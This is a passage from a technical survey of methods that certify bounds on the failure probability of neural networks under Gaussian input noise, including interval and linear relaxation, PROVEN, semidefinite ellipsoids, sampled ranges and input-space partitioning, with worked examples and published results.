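The bound must also cover the case where the earlier error points in the worst direction. Suppose a step doubles one coordinate and divides the other by ten. If the whole error lies along the shrinking coordinate, the step reduces it to a tenth of its size, but the bound doubles it. This overestimate by a factor of 20 can recur at every step.

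If every step has a stretch factor Λ below 1 and a discretisation error of at most ε, the bound settles at no more than εΛ/(1 − Λ), which is 0.09 for ε = 0.01 and Λ = 0.9. With the same ε and Λ = 1.1, the bound reaches about 12.8 after 50 steps.

Figueiredo and colleagues compared their bounds with distances measured from 500,000 samples, on a layer of three sigmoid neurons fed back into itself and on two standard control problems. Each approximation had 100 points.

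| System | Step | Measured W₂ | Proven bound | Bound from a single Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-neuron layer | 1 | 0.012 | 0.121 | 0.202 |
| Three-neuron layer | 50 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.356 |
| Mountain Car | 1 | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| Mountain Car | 50 | 0.068 | 3.18 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Quadruple-Tank (linear) | 1 | 0.082 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Quadruple-Tank (linear) | 50 | 0.077 | 0.479 | 0.479 |

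The separate constants keep the Mountain Car bound from exploding, but the bounds at step 50 are still 6 to 47 times the measured distances. They are also large compared with how much the systems' states and outputs vary. Calculated from the published weights and noise, the long-run output of the three-neuron layer has a root-mean-square spread of about 0.064, so a single point at its mean would be closer to the true distribution than the proven bound of 0.160. In Mountain Car, the clipped part of the state always lies in a square with a diagonal of about 2.4, and the added noise has a root-mean-square length of 0.14. These two facts alone limit the distance to about 2.6, which is tighter than the proven bound of 3.18.

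The largest network tested is a single layer with ten inputs and ten outputs. Its weight matrix is diagonal and nine of the ten weights are 0.03 or less, so it consists of ten separate neurons that barely respond to their inputs. Its whole output has a spread of about 0.012. It therefore provides little evidence of how well the method would handle ten interacting inputs. Figueiredo and colleagues ran everything on one core of a laptop processor but give no running times.

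### From a distance to a probability

To certify P(Y > 3), we have to turn a bound on the distance into a bound on an event. Let Y be the true output and Z the approximate one, coupled in the best way, and choose any e > 0. If Y exceeds 3, then either Z exceeds 3 − e or the two differ by at least e. If their average distance is at most w, the probability of the second case is at most w/e. Therefore

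P(Y > 3) ≤ P(Z > 3 − e) + w/e.

A small e makes the last term large, but with a large e we count too many harmless outputs as forbidden. Suppose w = 0.01 and the approximation is perfect, although we can't prove that it is. The best choice of e is about 0.3, where the two terms are 0.045 and 0.033, so we can prove only that P(Y > 3) is at most 0.078, more than three times the true 0.0228. The three-component mixture, with its proven distance of 0.098, gives a bound of about 0.25, which is worse than the 0.160 that Cantelli's inequality gave from the exact mean and variance.

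A bound on W₂ is more useful here, because the last term becomes (w/e)². The table assumes a perfect approximation in both cases.

| Threshold | True probability | Proven from W₁ ≤ 0.01 | Proven from W₂ ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0228 | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.011 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0031 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The same argument in the other direction gives lower bounds. If W₂ ≤ 0.01, P(Y > 3) is at least 0.0115, but if we know only that W₁ ≤ 0.01, it could be zero.

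The gap widens for rare events because moving a tiny amount of probability a long way changes the distance very little. Moving one thousandth of the mass by 10 units changes W₁ by at most 0.01, yet that thousandth may be the whole probability of a failure. W₂ does better because squaring the distance penalises long moves more heavily, but at a threshold of 8 its bound is still more than ten million times too high. The concentration inequality from the section on full covariances gave 7 × 10⁻¹¹ at the same threshold. Total variation distance would limit the error in every event's probability without any e, but between a set of points and a continuous distribution it equals its maximum of 1, however many points there are.

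More points reduce the distance, but the bound on the probability tightens slowly. Near the threshold, its excess over the true probability shrinks roughly like the square root of W₁, so halving the excess means reducing W₁ to a quarter. To prove that P(Y > 3) is at most 0.03, the W₁ bound w must be about 0.00024. In one dimension, a grid needs about 165 points to reach W₂ ≤ 0.01. With ten independent inputs of the same variance and Λ = 1, it needs about 520 values per input, or about 10²⁷ runs of the network.

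Much of that effort goes into parts of the distribution that don't matter for the threshold. A small Wasserstein distance guarantees that every mean, every standard deviation and the rough shape of the whole distribution are close to the true ones. To bound the probability of a single forbidden event, here an output above 3, it is enough to know which cells can produce it and how probable those cells are. The partition methods in a later section work this way.

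## Interval and linear bounds under Gaussian noise

As the first section noted, a worst-case proof that no input in a region B gives a forbidden output also limits the probability of failure:

P(forbidden output) ≤ P(X lies outside B).

The Gaussian probability outside a box is easy to compute, but it is difficult to choose a region that holds nearly all the noise and is small enough for the proof to succeed.

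### Pushing a box through the network

Interval propagation uses a box. We cut off the Gaussian at r standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate, which gives each input a range from l to u. For an affine layer y = Ax + b, let A₊ hold the positive weights and A₋ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then

A₊l + A₋u + b ≤ y ≤ A₊u + A₋l + b,

and a ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The whole pass takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary run.

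In the running example with r = 1.5, the box is the interval from −0.5 to 2.5. When X lies in it, ReLU(X) is at most 2.5 and ReLU(−X) is at most 0.5, so Y is at most 3. X falls outside the box with probability 0.134, so the certified upper bound on P(Y > 3) is 0.134. No other single box, centred or not, gives a smaller bound.

The bound is almost six times the true probability of 0.0228 because interval bounds do not account for the dependence between neurons. The two hidden neurons are never active together, so the true maximum output on this box is 2.5. With r = 2, the true maximum is 3, but the intervals give 3 + 1 = 4, so the proof fails.

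*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example with two hidden layers of two neurons each. The input x₁ ranges over [−2, 2] and x₂ over [−1, 3], and the first two pre-activations are 2x₁ + x₂ and −3x₁ + 4x₂. Their maxima are 7 and 18, but the first requires x₁ = 2 and the second x₁ = −2. Interval propagation treats both maxima as attainable at once and puts the output between −56 and 32, while the true range is −33 to 18.9.

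The error compounds with depth. Suppose a layer turns x₁ and x₂ into (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with biases large enough to keep both ReLUs active. Ten such layers return the original input plus a constant, because the second layer in each pair undoes the first. But every layer widens the intervals by a factor of √2, so the final intervals are 32 times too wide. For similar layers with n neurons, the factor can be as large as √n per layer.

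### Boxes in high dimension

Each added coordinate lowers the probability that a Gaussian sample falls inside a box. The table gives this probability for independent Gaussian noise on a single input coordinate, on a 784-pixel digit and on the 224 by 224 colour image from the first section.

| Half-width of the box | 1 input | 784 inputs | 150,528 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 0.954 | 10⁻¹⁶ | practically 0 |
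| 3σ | 0.997 | 0.12 | practically 0 |
| 4σ | 0.99994 | 0.95 | 0.00007 |
| 5σ | 0.9999994 | 0.9996 | 0.92 |

The half-width therefore has to grow with the dimension, though only slowly. A high-dimensional box also contains many inputs that the noise almost never produces, which is a larger problem. For the digit, the corners of the 4σ box are 112σ from the centre, while a typical noise vector has length 28σ. A neuron that adds up all 784 pixels with equal weights reaches its extremes at two of these corners, so its range over the box extends 112 of its standard deviations on either side of the mean.

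A smaller box would give narrower ranges, but it would leave more probability outside, which would soon make the bound useless. Subdividing the box reduces this tradeoff, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) does so for Gaussian inputs.

### Lines above and below a ReLU

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by linear functions of the previous layer, and ultimately of the input. This preserves some of the dependence that interval bounds lose, so opposing effects of the same input can cancel.

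Suppose a pre-activation z lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU is exactly z, and if u is at most zero, it is exactly 0. Otherwise the ReLU is undecided, and two lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, such a relaxation may include activations that no real input produces, but it must never exclude one that some input does.

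We bound the output from above by working backwards from the last layer. We replace each ReLU with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with its lower line if its coefficient is negative. Doing this layer by layer leaves an affine function of the input that bounds the network's output from above everywhere in the box. Swapping the choice of lines gives a lower bound. This procedure is exact in the ten-layer example above because it multiplies the weight matrices together before computing ranges.

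*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced a widely used version called CROWN, which can choose the slope α separately for each neuron. On Marzari and colleagues' example, CROWN narrows the output range from [−56, 32] to [−42, 24.3]. On an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN proved that no change up to a certain size per pixel could move the answer to the second most likely label. That size averaged 0.0247, compared with 0.0226 for an earlier method, Fast-Lin. The smallest change with which an attack succeeded averaged 0.0856, well above what CROWN could rule out.

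#### Why a larger box can be worse

With a box of r = 2 in the running example, X lies between −1 and 3. The upper lines are

ReLU(X) ≤ 3(X + 1)/4 and ReLU(−X) ≤ (3 − X)/4,

and their sum is U(X) = 1.5 + 0.5X. This reaches 3 only at the right-hand edge of the box, so a forbidden output requires an input outside it. Linear relaxation therefore certifies that P(Y > 3) is at most 0.0455, a third of the interval bound.

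For r ≥ 1, the combined upper line is U(X) = r + (X − 1)/r. The probability that Y exceeds 3 is at most the probability that X lies outside the box plus the probability that X lies inside it and U(X) > 3.

| Box | Probability outside | Largest Y from intervals | Interval bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 0.134 | 3 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| r = 2 | 0.0455 | 4 | 1 | 0.0455 |
| r = 2.5 | 0.0124 | 5 | 1 | 0.112 |
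| r = 3 | 0.0027 | 6 | 1 | 0.50 |

The upper line joins the ends of the V-shaped graph of |x|, so widening the box raises the line everywhere between them. At the mean input, the line's height is r, although the network's output is 1. With r = 3, the line reaches the forbidden threshold at the mean, so the half of the inputs to the right of the mean count as possible failures. Widening the box reduces the probability outside it by 0.043, but inputs with a total probability of almost 0.5 inside the box then count as possible failures.

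The same thing happens at every undecided ReLU. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at the kink, where it is −lu/(u − l) too high, or a quarter of the range's width when the range is symmetric about zero. Doubling both l and u doubles this gap, and the weights of later layers can enlarge it further.

A box does not have to be centred on the mean. For X between −3 and 3, the two upper lines add up to exactly 3, and the probability that X falls outside the box is 0.0228, which is the true answer. We can pick this box only because we already know which inputs are safe.

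The lower bound does not require restricting the input to a box. The inequalities ReLU(X) ≥ X and ReLU(−X) ≥ 0 hold for every input, so Y ≥ X and P(Y > 3) ≥ P(X > 3) = 0.02275. This is the same value as the earlier linearised estimate. A tangent does not usually give a bound, but it does here because |x| is convex.

No straight line stays above a ReLU for all inputs, because its slope would have to be at least 1 for large positive inputs and at most 0 for large negative ones. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem with unbounded random weights by using piecewise affine bounds instead of a single affine function. For Gaussian input noise, the simplest remedy is to cut off the tails and account for them separately.

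### PROVEN: a closed form for the failure probability

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, made the step from worst-case bounds to probabilities. Let g(x) be the correct label's score minus a wrong label's, and suppose that linear relaxation has produced affine functions with

g_L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ g_U(x).

Whenever g_L is positive, so is g, and whenever g is positive, so is g_U. It follows that

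P(g_L(X) > 0) ≤ P(g(X) > 0) ≤ P(g_U(X) > 0).

This is their main theorem, with zero as the threshold. If X is Gaussian, so are g_L(X) and g_U(X). Writing g_L(x) = aᵀx + d gives a closed form for the lower bound:

P(g_L(X) > 0) = Φ((aᵀμ + d)/√(aᵀΣa)).

The worst-case method has already computed a and d, so computing the probability takes almost no extra work. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) judge in *BaB-prob* that PROVEN scales better than any other analytical method of probabilistic verification.

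#### The mass outside the box

The inequalities between g_L, g and g_U hold only inside the box, and a Gaussian always has some mass outside it. Weng and colleagues therefore limit the noise so that the box reaches three standard deviations, which they describe as covering 99.7 per cent of the density. They do not subtract the remaining 0.3 per cent, and they write their formulas for the Gaussian case with an approximation sign.

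The result needs a correction to be a certificate. For the running example with r = 1.5, U(X) has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.667, so the closed form gives 0.0122 as an upper bound on P(Y > 3), but the true probability is almost twice as large. To correct the bounds, we add q, the probability that X falls outside the box, to the upper bound and subtract it from the lower one.

In high dimension, q can be large. A box extending three standard deviations either side of the mean contains 99.7 per cent of the noise on one coordinate, but only 12 per cent of the noise on 784 independent pixels, so q is 0.88. The corrected lower bound on the probability of a correct answer therefore cannot exceed 0.12. To bring q below 0.0001, the box must extend about 5.3 standard deviations. If the box size is fixed, the standard deviation of the noise must fall by 43 per cent. This is a substantial loss,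 but the method is still usable.

#### The experiments

The main experiments avoid this problem by using bounded, independent and symmetric noise between −ε and ε on each pixel. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the probability of an error by

exp(−(aᵀμ + d)²/(2ε²‖a‖²)),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. Weng and colleagues searched for the largest ε at which they could prove a correct answer with a given probability. (Their description limits the noise to the worst-case radius, where the worst-case certificate already holds with certainty. The larger radii make sense only if the noise grew along with ε.) They call this probability a confidence, but it describes how often the noisy input gets the right answer, not how much to trust a sampled bound. The table gives averages over ten images for networks with 1,024 neurons per layer.

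| Network | Worst case | Correct with probability 99.99% | Correct with probability 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.0240 | 0.0352 | 0.0360 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 |

Allowing an error in one case in 10,000 raises the radius by 76 per cent for the smallest network in the table but by only 11 per cent for the deepest. Comparing the margins alone would suggest larger gains. If all 784 coefficients of a digit are equal, the worst case can move g_L by 28ε‖a‖, while the Hoeffding bound needs a margin of only 4.3ε‖a‖.

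In the last column, lowering the required probability from 99.99 to 5 per cent hardly changes the radius, so the treatment of the noise is no longer the limiting factor. The limit now comes from the relaxation, which becomes looser as the box grows, so that g_L soon falls below zero even at the clean image. This is also why a better relaxation matters. The gain for two layers was 76 per cent with CROWN's bounds but only 23 per cent with Fast-Lin's.

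### Ellipsoids by semidefinite programming

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, replace the box with an ellipsoid, which matches the shape of the Gaussian. The set

(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ χ²_n(p)

contains the input with probability exactly p. Here χ²_n(p) is the value that the squared length of a standard Gaussian vector in n dimensions stays below with probability p. If every input in the ellipsoid gives an allowed output, the probability of failure is at most 1 − p.

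For a digit with independent pixel noise, the 95 per cent ellipsoid is a ball of radius 29σ. The neuron that adds all pixels equally then ranges up to 29 standard deviations either side of its mean, instead of 112. Fazlyab and colleagues also cover noise whose distribution is unknown except for its mean and covariance. The radius then becomes √(n/(1 − p)) standard deviations, or 125σ for the digit.

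To bound the network over the ellipsoid, they describe each ReLU y = max(0, z) by three conditions that together are equivalent to it:

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y² = zy.

For every pair of neurons in a layer, the method adds the condition (y_j − y_i)² ≤ (y_j − y_i)(z_j − z_i), which holds because a ReLU never increases a difference or reverses its sign. A semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices, then searches for weights on all these conditions so that their weighted sum proves that the output lies in a second ellipsoid. The program makes that ellipsoid as small as it can.

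The running example shows how quadratic conditions can capture dependence. Write y₁ and y₂ for the two hidden neurons, so that y₁² = xy₁ and y₂² = −xy₂. Adding these two equations and rearranging gives

(y₁ + y₂)² = x² − (x − y₁ + y₂)² ≤ x².

The conditions therefore imply that Y is at most |x|. In one dimension the ellipsoid is an interval, and choosing the interval from −1 to 3 again certifies a bound of 0.0455.

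The number of pairwise conditions grows with the square of the width, so a layer of 1,000 neurons has almost half a million. Fazlyab and colleagues tested random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. They plotted the 95 per cent output ellipsoids against 10,000 samples but did not report how tight the ellipsoids were. The method can be applied one layer at a time only if no layer is wider than the one before it and every weight matrix has full rank. Otherwise a single, larger program has to cover the whole network. Wang and Tsiotras conclude that the method does not scale even to medium-sized networks.

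### A band for each neuron

Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, prove a bound for Gaussian noise without restricting the input to any region. Their network, DeepGOF-1, takes 36 numbers that summarise where a medical risk model's predictions differ from the actual outcomes. Its score should exceed a threshold if the risk model is wrong. In the proof, the input is tv + e, where v is a fixed pattern of errors, t is its strength and e is standard Gaussian noise. The aim is to rule out a score at or below the threshold.

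The basic proof runs CROWN with a random input:

1. For each neuron, backward substitution gives linear functions of the input below and above its pre-activation. Both are Gaussian, with known means and standard deviations.
2. The neuron's range extends from 4.47 standard deviations below the mean of the lower function to 4.47 above the mean of the upper one. Each end fails with probability 3.9 × 10⁻⁶.
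3. The ReLU's lines over this range feed into the bounds for the next layer.
4. There are 3,200 ReLU and maximum units with two ends each, so the probability that any end fails is at most 0.025. The final lower function may fall below the threshold with another 0.025, which limits the total to 0.05.

Adding the failure probabilities in this way is called a union bound. It requires no assumption about how the neurons depend on each other, and it avoids the corners that make boxes loose. The table compares the ranges of two first-layer neurons for a noisy digit, in standard deviations either side of each neuron's mean.

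| Method | Neuron adding 784 pixels equally | Neuron reading one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Box holding 95% of the noise | 112 | 4 |
| Ellipsoid holding 95% | 29 | 29 |
| Bands for 3,200 units, all holding with probability at least 97.5% | 4.47 | 4.47 |

Even so, the certificate is loose. The strength t grows with the square root of the number of patients, so Ebrahim and colleagues express the results as sample sizes. For one pattern, the network detects the error with probability 0.95 from 73 patients, but the basic proof needs about 4,100. Across the five patterns tested, the certified sample size was 21 to 56 times the true one.

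The union bound contributes little to this looseness. In 200,000 random draws per pattern, at least one range failed in 0.35 per cent of cases, compared with the 2.5 per cent allowed. A refined version counts only the ranges that the final bound relies on, so it assigns no failure probability to, for example, a lower line through zero, which holds for every input. This reduced the certified t by only 4 to 6 per cent. The 4,100 patients fall to 3,790, and the certified numbers are still 19 to 52 times too high. Most of the looseness comes from the relaxation, because more than 2,000 of the 3,200 units are undecided at the relevant strengths and the errors compound through ten layers. Ebrahim and colleagues tried tighter relaxations and other substitutes, but none brought the certified sample size much below ten times the true one. A certificate based on sampling, which does not bound the network,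 came within 3 per cent.

### Ranges from samples

Marzari and colleagues use sampling only to find the ranges of the hidden neurons. Their method, PT-LiRPA, draws random inputs uniformly from a box and runs the network on each. It takes the smallest and largest values observed at each neuron as l and u, then applies the usual linear relaxation. Sampled ranges are never wider than the true ones, and usually much narrower than those from interval propagation, so the lines lie closer to the ReLU.

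The price is that some inputs may fall outside the sampled ranges, where the lines are no longer valid. To limit how many do, the method relies on a classical result about tolerance limits. With n draws, at least a fraction R of all inputs should lie within a neuron's range with confidence ψ if

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln R.

For ψ = R = 0.99 this gives 459 draws. However, this is the standard formula for a single limit, either the minimum or the maximum. For both limits together, 459 draws give only 94 per cent confidence, and reaching 99 per cent takes 662. Marzari and colleagues also use extreme value theory to bound how far the true minimum can lie below the sampled one.

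At a confidence of at least 99 per cent, the reported certified radii for PT-LiRPA are up to 3.31 times those of PROVEN and up to 3.62 times those of worst-case methods. These comparisons mix different guarantees, since a worst-case certificate covers every input in the box, while PT-LiRPA may miss a small fraction of them.

That fraction also assumes inputs spread evenly over the box, so it doesn't directly limit the failure probability under Gaussian noise. Drawing the samples from the Gaussian would fix this and make the box unnecessary, but the ranges must then hold for all neurons at once. For 3,200 neurons, a total failure probability of 0.025 and 99 per cent confidence, Marzari and colleagues' formula requires about 1.6 million draws per neuron. If the same number of ordinary runs produced no forbidden output, that would certify a failure probability below 3 in a million with the same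 confidence, without any relaxation.

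## Splitting the input space to bound the distribution function

Cutting the region into cells eases the conflict between loose bounds over a large box and too much noise outside a small one. In a small enough cell, we can usually prove either that every input gives an allowed output or that every input gives a forbidden one. The remaining cells are undecided. The cells overlap only at their edges, so their Gaussian masses add up, and

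forbidden mass ≤ P(forbidden output) ≤ forbidden mass + undecided mass.

Inputs outside all the cells count as undecided. The total probability of undecided inputs is the gap between the two bounds, so it measures how loose the certificate is. We can tighten the certificate by splitting the input space further.

For the running example, take the interval from −2 to 4, three standard deviations on either side of the mean, and cut it at 0. On the left cell the network computes −X, which is at most 2, so the whole cell is allowed. On the right cell it computes X, so the forbidden part runs from 3 to 4 and has mass Φ(3) − Φ(2) = 0.0214. The undecided mass outside the interval is 0.0027. Therefore P(Y > 3) must lie between 0.0214 and 0.0241, and the true value is 0.0228. The same two cells work for every other threshold, so they bound the whole cumulative distribution function F(y) = P(Y ≤ y)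 to within 0.0027.

In several dimensions, the regions on which a ReLU network is affine are polytopes with slanted sides, so their Gaussian masses are hard to compute, unlike in this example. Boxes have simple Gaussian masses, but their sides no longer follow the boundary between allowed and forbidden inputs. One approach therefore uses polytopes and approximates the density, while the other uses boxes and approximates the boundary.

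### Polytopes with an approximate density

Kofnov and colleagues use polytopes. For a ReLU network and a threshold y, they compute F(y) in four steps:

1. An existing algorithm for graphics cards lists the polytopes on which the network is affine, with the affine map for each.
2. Adding the condition "output ≤ y" to a polytope cuts it with a flat face, which leaves another polytope.
3. They divide each of these into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three).
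4. They integrate the input density over every simplex and add the results.

If the density is a polynomial on each piece, a known formula gives the fourth step exactly, so F(y) is also exact. Kofnov and colleagues demonstrated this on a network with three hidden layers of 12 neurons that classifies the flowers in the Iris data from two measurements. They gave the inputs Beta distributions whose densities are the polynomials 6x(1 − x) and 12x²(1 − x) between 0 and 1. The computed curve coincided with the one estimated from 100,000 random samples.

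A Gaussian density is not a polynomial, so the method cuts the simplices more finely and replaces the density on each with constant lower and upper bounds. In the running example, the density falls from 0.0540 to 0.0044 over the forbidden stretch from 3 to 4. With k equal pieces, the upper and lower sums differ by 0.0496/k, so about 100 pieces reduce the gap to 0.0005. This is hardly necessary with one input, since Φ gives the mass directly, but there is usually no such shortcut for a slanted polytope in several dimensions.

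The theory also requires the input to stay inside a bounded box. For truly Gaussian noise, we have to add the probability outside the box to the upper bound on F, as in the example above.

#### Other activations

For networks with other activations, Kofnov and colleagues build two ReLU networks that bound the original from below and above on the box. They first find the range of each neuron by interval propagation and split it wherever the activation changes between convex and concave. On a convex stretch, chords lie above the curve and tangents below it, and on a concave stretch the reverse holds. The chords and tangents form piecewise linear bounds, which a few ReLUs can reproduce exactly. When combining layers, they use the sign of each weight to choose between a neuron's upper and lower bounds, as in linear relaxation.

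The upper network has larger outputs, so it is less likely to stay below a threshold. Its distribution function is therefore a lower bound on F, and the lower network's is an upper bound. For an Iris network with tanh activations, the gap between the two enclosing networks was visible with five segments per convex or concave stretch, but almost disappeared with ten. We would expect this, because the error of a chord or tangent shrinks roughly with the square of the segment's length.

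The construction also covers functions that are not monotonic or that take several inputs. It represents |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), as in the running example, and the product x₁x₂ as ½((x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²). It can handle softmax as well, because the logarithm of softmax is x_i − log Σ e^(x_j), a chain of monotonic functions and sums.

As the pieces shrink, both bounds converge to F(y) at every y where F is continuous. They may not converge at a jump, where the output takes a single value with positive probability. For example, the neuron ReLU(Y − 3) is zero with probability 0.977, but an upper network that lies slightly above it everywhere would never output zero.

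#### The experiments

The Diabetes network had three layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, and each of 73 test cases had Gaussian noise on one input. For Iris and Wine, Kofnov and colleagues reused trained networks and test cases from an earlier method by Krapf and others. In these test cases, a quarter or half of the data values had been deleted, and a Gaussian mixture described what the missing values might have been. The table gives the average gap between the two bounds on F.

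| Data set | Values deleted | 1 uncertain input | 2 uncertain inputs | 3 uncertain inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | none | 0.013 | – | – |
| Iris | 25% | 0.010 | 0.012 | – |
| Iris | 50% | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.069 |
| Wine | 25% | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| Wine | 50% | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.066 |

An average gap of 0.01 is small enough for many purposes, but one of 0.07 is too wide to certify a failure probability of a few per cent unless the gap is smaller near the threshold. The smallest value in the table is based on only two test cases. Kofnov and colleagues give no running times, so the table doesn't show how much computation it takes to reach a given gap.

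They emphasise that other estimates often fell outside their bounds. On Diabetes, this happened at 7 of 20 thresholds for Monte Carlo sampling and at 18 of 20 for Krapf's method. But with 100 million samples, the standard error of a Monte Carlo probability is at most 0.00005. An estimate that accurate can miss the interval only if the true value is very close to one of the bounds, which happens mainly where F is flat and the bounds nearly meet. The Monte Carlo misses are therefore evidence that the bounds are very tight there, but little evidence against sampling.

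### Boxes and repeated halving

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) divides the input space into boxes. The algorithm starts with the whole space as one undecided box. At each step it takes the most probable undecided boxes, bounds the network's outputs on them with CROWN, sets aside those whose outputs are provably all allowed or all forbidden, and splits each of the others in two.

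Cells may be unbounded, so the Gaussian's tails need no separate treatment. The first cut along an unbounded coordinate is at 0, and later cuts fall at 1, 2, 4 and so on, or at −1, −2, −4. On the running example this rule gives the following bounds on P(Y > 3). (We can count an output of exactly 3 either way, since its probability is zero.)

| Cuts so far | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
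| 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.317 |
| also −1 and 4 | 0.00135 | 0.181 |
| also 3 | 0.02275 | 0.0455 |
| also −2 | 0.02275 | 0.0241 |
| also −4 and −3 | 0.02278 | 0.02278 |

Nine cuts give the exact answer, but only because they happen to land on the kink and on the threshold. With a threshold of 3.1, the two cells containing 3.1 and −3.1 would always stay undecided, though each further cut would halve their width.

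If the inputs are correlated, the probability mass of a box has no simple formula. Boetius and colleagues solve this by factoring the covariance as Σ = AAᵀ and placing a layer Az + μ in front of the network. The layer's input z is a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates, so the mass of a box in z is a product of one-dimensional probabilities.

With several inputs, the algorithm must also select which coordinate to cut. One rule cuts the longest side. A second rule uses interval arithmetic to predict which cut would improve the bounds most, and it is faster in practice. Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true probability under the first rule, or under a mixture that applies the first rule every few cuts, but not under the second rule alone. The proof assumes that the output equals the threshold with probability zero.

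Their main test used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks for uncrewed aircraft, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The inputs were uniformly distributed over a box rather than Gaussian, and the task was to bound the share of inputs for which a network violates a standard safety property. The table shows the bounds for three of the networks. The exact values come from another tool, ProVe_SLR, which took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours per network.

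| Running time | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact value | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |

The algorithm computed all the bounds on a desktop computer without a graphics card. In a second ACAS Xu test, where noise affected only two of the five inputs, it took 21 seconds on average. An earlier tool, SpaceScanner, took a reported 33 minutes per problem on better hardware, though with different reference inputs.

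### Cutting along the safety boundary

Halving a box ignores where the boundary between allowed and forbidden regions lies, so it may take many cuts to separate out a large allowed region. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* uses random samples to decide where to cut. Its "probabilistic hulls" are boxes whose sides are parallel to the principal axes of the Gaussian.

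To find those axes, the method diagonalises the covariance matrix. In the new coordinates the inputs are independent, with means μ_i and standard deviations σ_i, and the hull from a_i to b_i in each coordinate has mass

Π_i [Φ((b_i − μ_i)/σ_i) − Φ((a_i − μ_i)/σ_i)].

For example, two inputs, each with variance 1, and with correlation 0.9 have principal axes along their sum and their difference, with variances 1.9 and 0.1. A hull extending two standard deviations in each direction along both axes is long and narrow, and its mass is 0.954² = 0.911.

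The method starts with one large hull that contains more than 99.999 per cent of the noise. To divide a hull, it samples points inside it, partly from the Gaussian and partly uniformly, and runs the network on each. If some outputs are allowed and others forbidden, it samples more points and mostly keeps those with outputs close to the boundary. It then fits a regression tree, which predicts a number through a series of tests of the form "is coordinate i below c?". Each leaf of the tree is a smaller hull. The method uses CROWN to try to prove that the outputs from each leaf are all allowed or all forbidden, then divides the most probable hull that is still undecided.

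The samples determine only where the cuts go. An unlucky set of samples can loosen the bounds but can't invalidate them, because the method counts a hull as allowed or forbidden only after proving that it is. The bounds also remain valid despite the small probability mass outside the first hull, because the method computes the upper bound on the failure probability by subtracting the proven allowed mass from 1.

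On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the hull method left an undecided mass of 0.015 to 0.076 and took 47 to 386 seconds with a graphics card. ProbStar, an earlier tool that follows the linear pieces of a ReLU network, left 0.046 to 0.120 undecided and took 145 to 747 seconds on ordinary processors. Without parallel processing, ProbStar took 2.3 to 23 times as long as the hull method.

The hull method proved a tighter upper bound on the failure probability than ProbStar on all nine networks, and the upper bound is usually more important for safety. ProbStar proved a tighter lower bound on eight of them. On network 1-6, the hull method put the failure probability between 0 and 0.0153, and ProbStar put it between 0.0028 and 0.0663. If both are correct, the probability is between 0.0028 and 0.0153, a narrower range than either tool gives alone.

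The comparison with branch and bound is less informative. A basic version that always halves the longest side did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. On versions of the networks retrained with tanh activations, it left 0.016 to 0.232 undecided, compared with 0.014 to 0.078 for hulls, and reached the 30-minute time limit on seven of the nine. But this version omits the faster cutting rule that Boetius and colleagues used in their own experiments, while the hull method ran with the best of 250 settings, chosen on network 1-6, one of the nine test networks. It is therefore unclear whether hulls would beat the full branch-and-bound algorithm.

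### Working with frequencies instead of cells

Pilipovsky and others presented a different approach in 2023, which the hull paper describes as estimating the safe probability in the frequency domain. It relies on the characteristic function ψ(t) = E[e^(itY)], the Fourier transform of a distribution. An affine layer changes a characteristic function by a simple exact rule, and adding independent variables multiplies their characteristic functions. A standard inversion formula then recovers the tail probability:

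P(Y > y) = ½ + (1/π) ∫₀^∞ Im(e^(−ity) ψ(t))/t dt.

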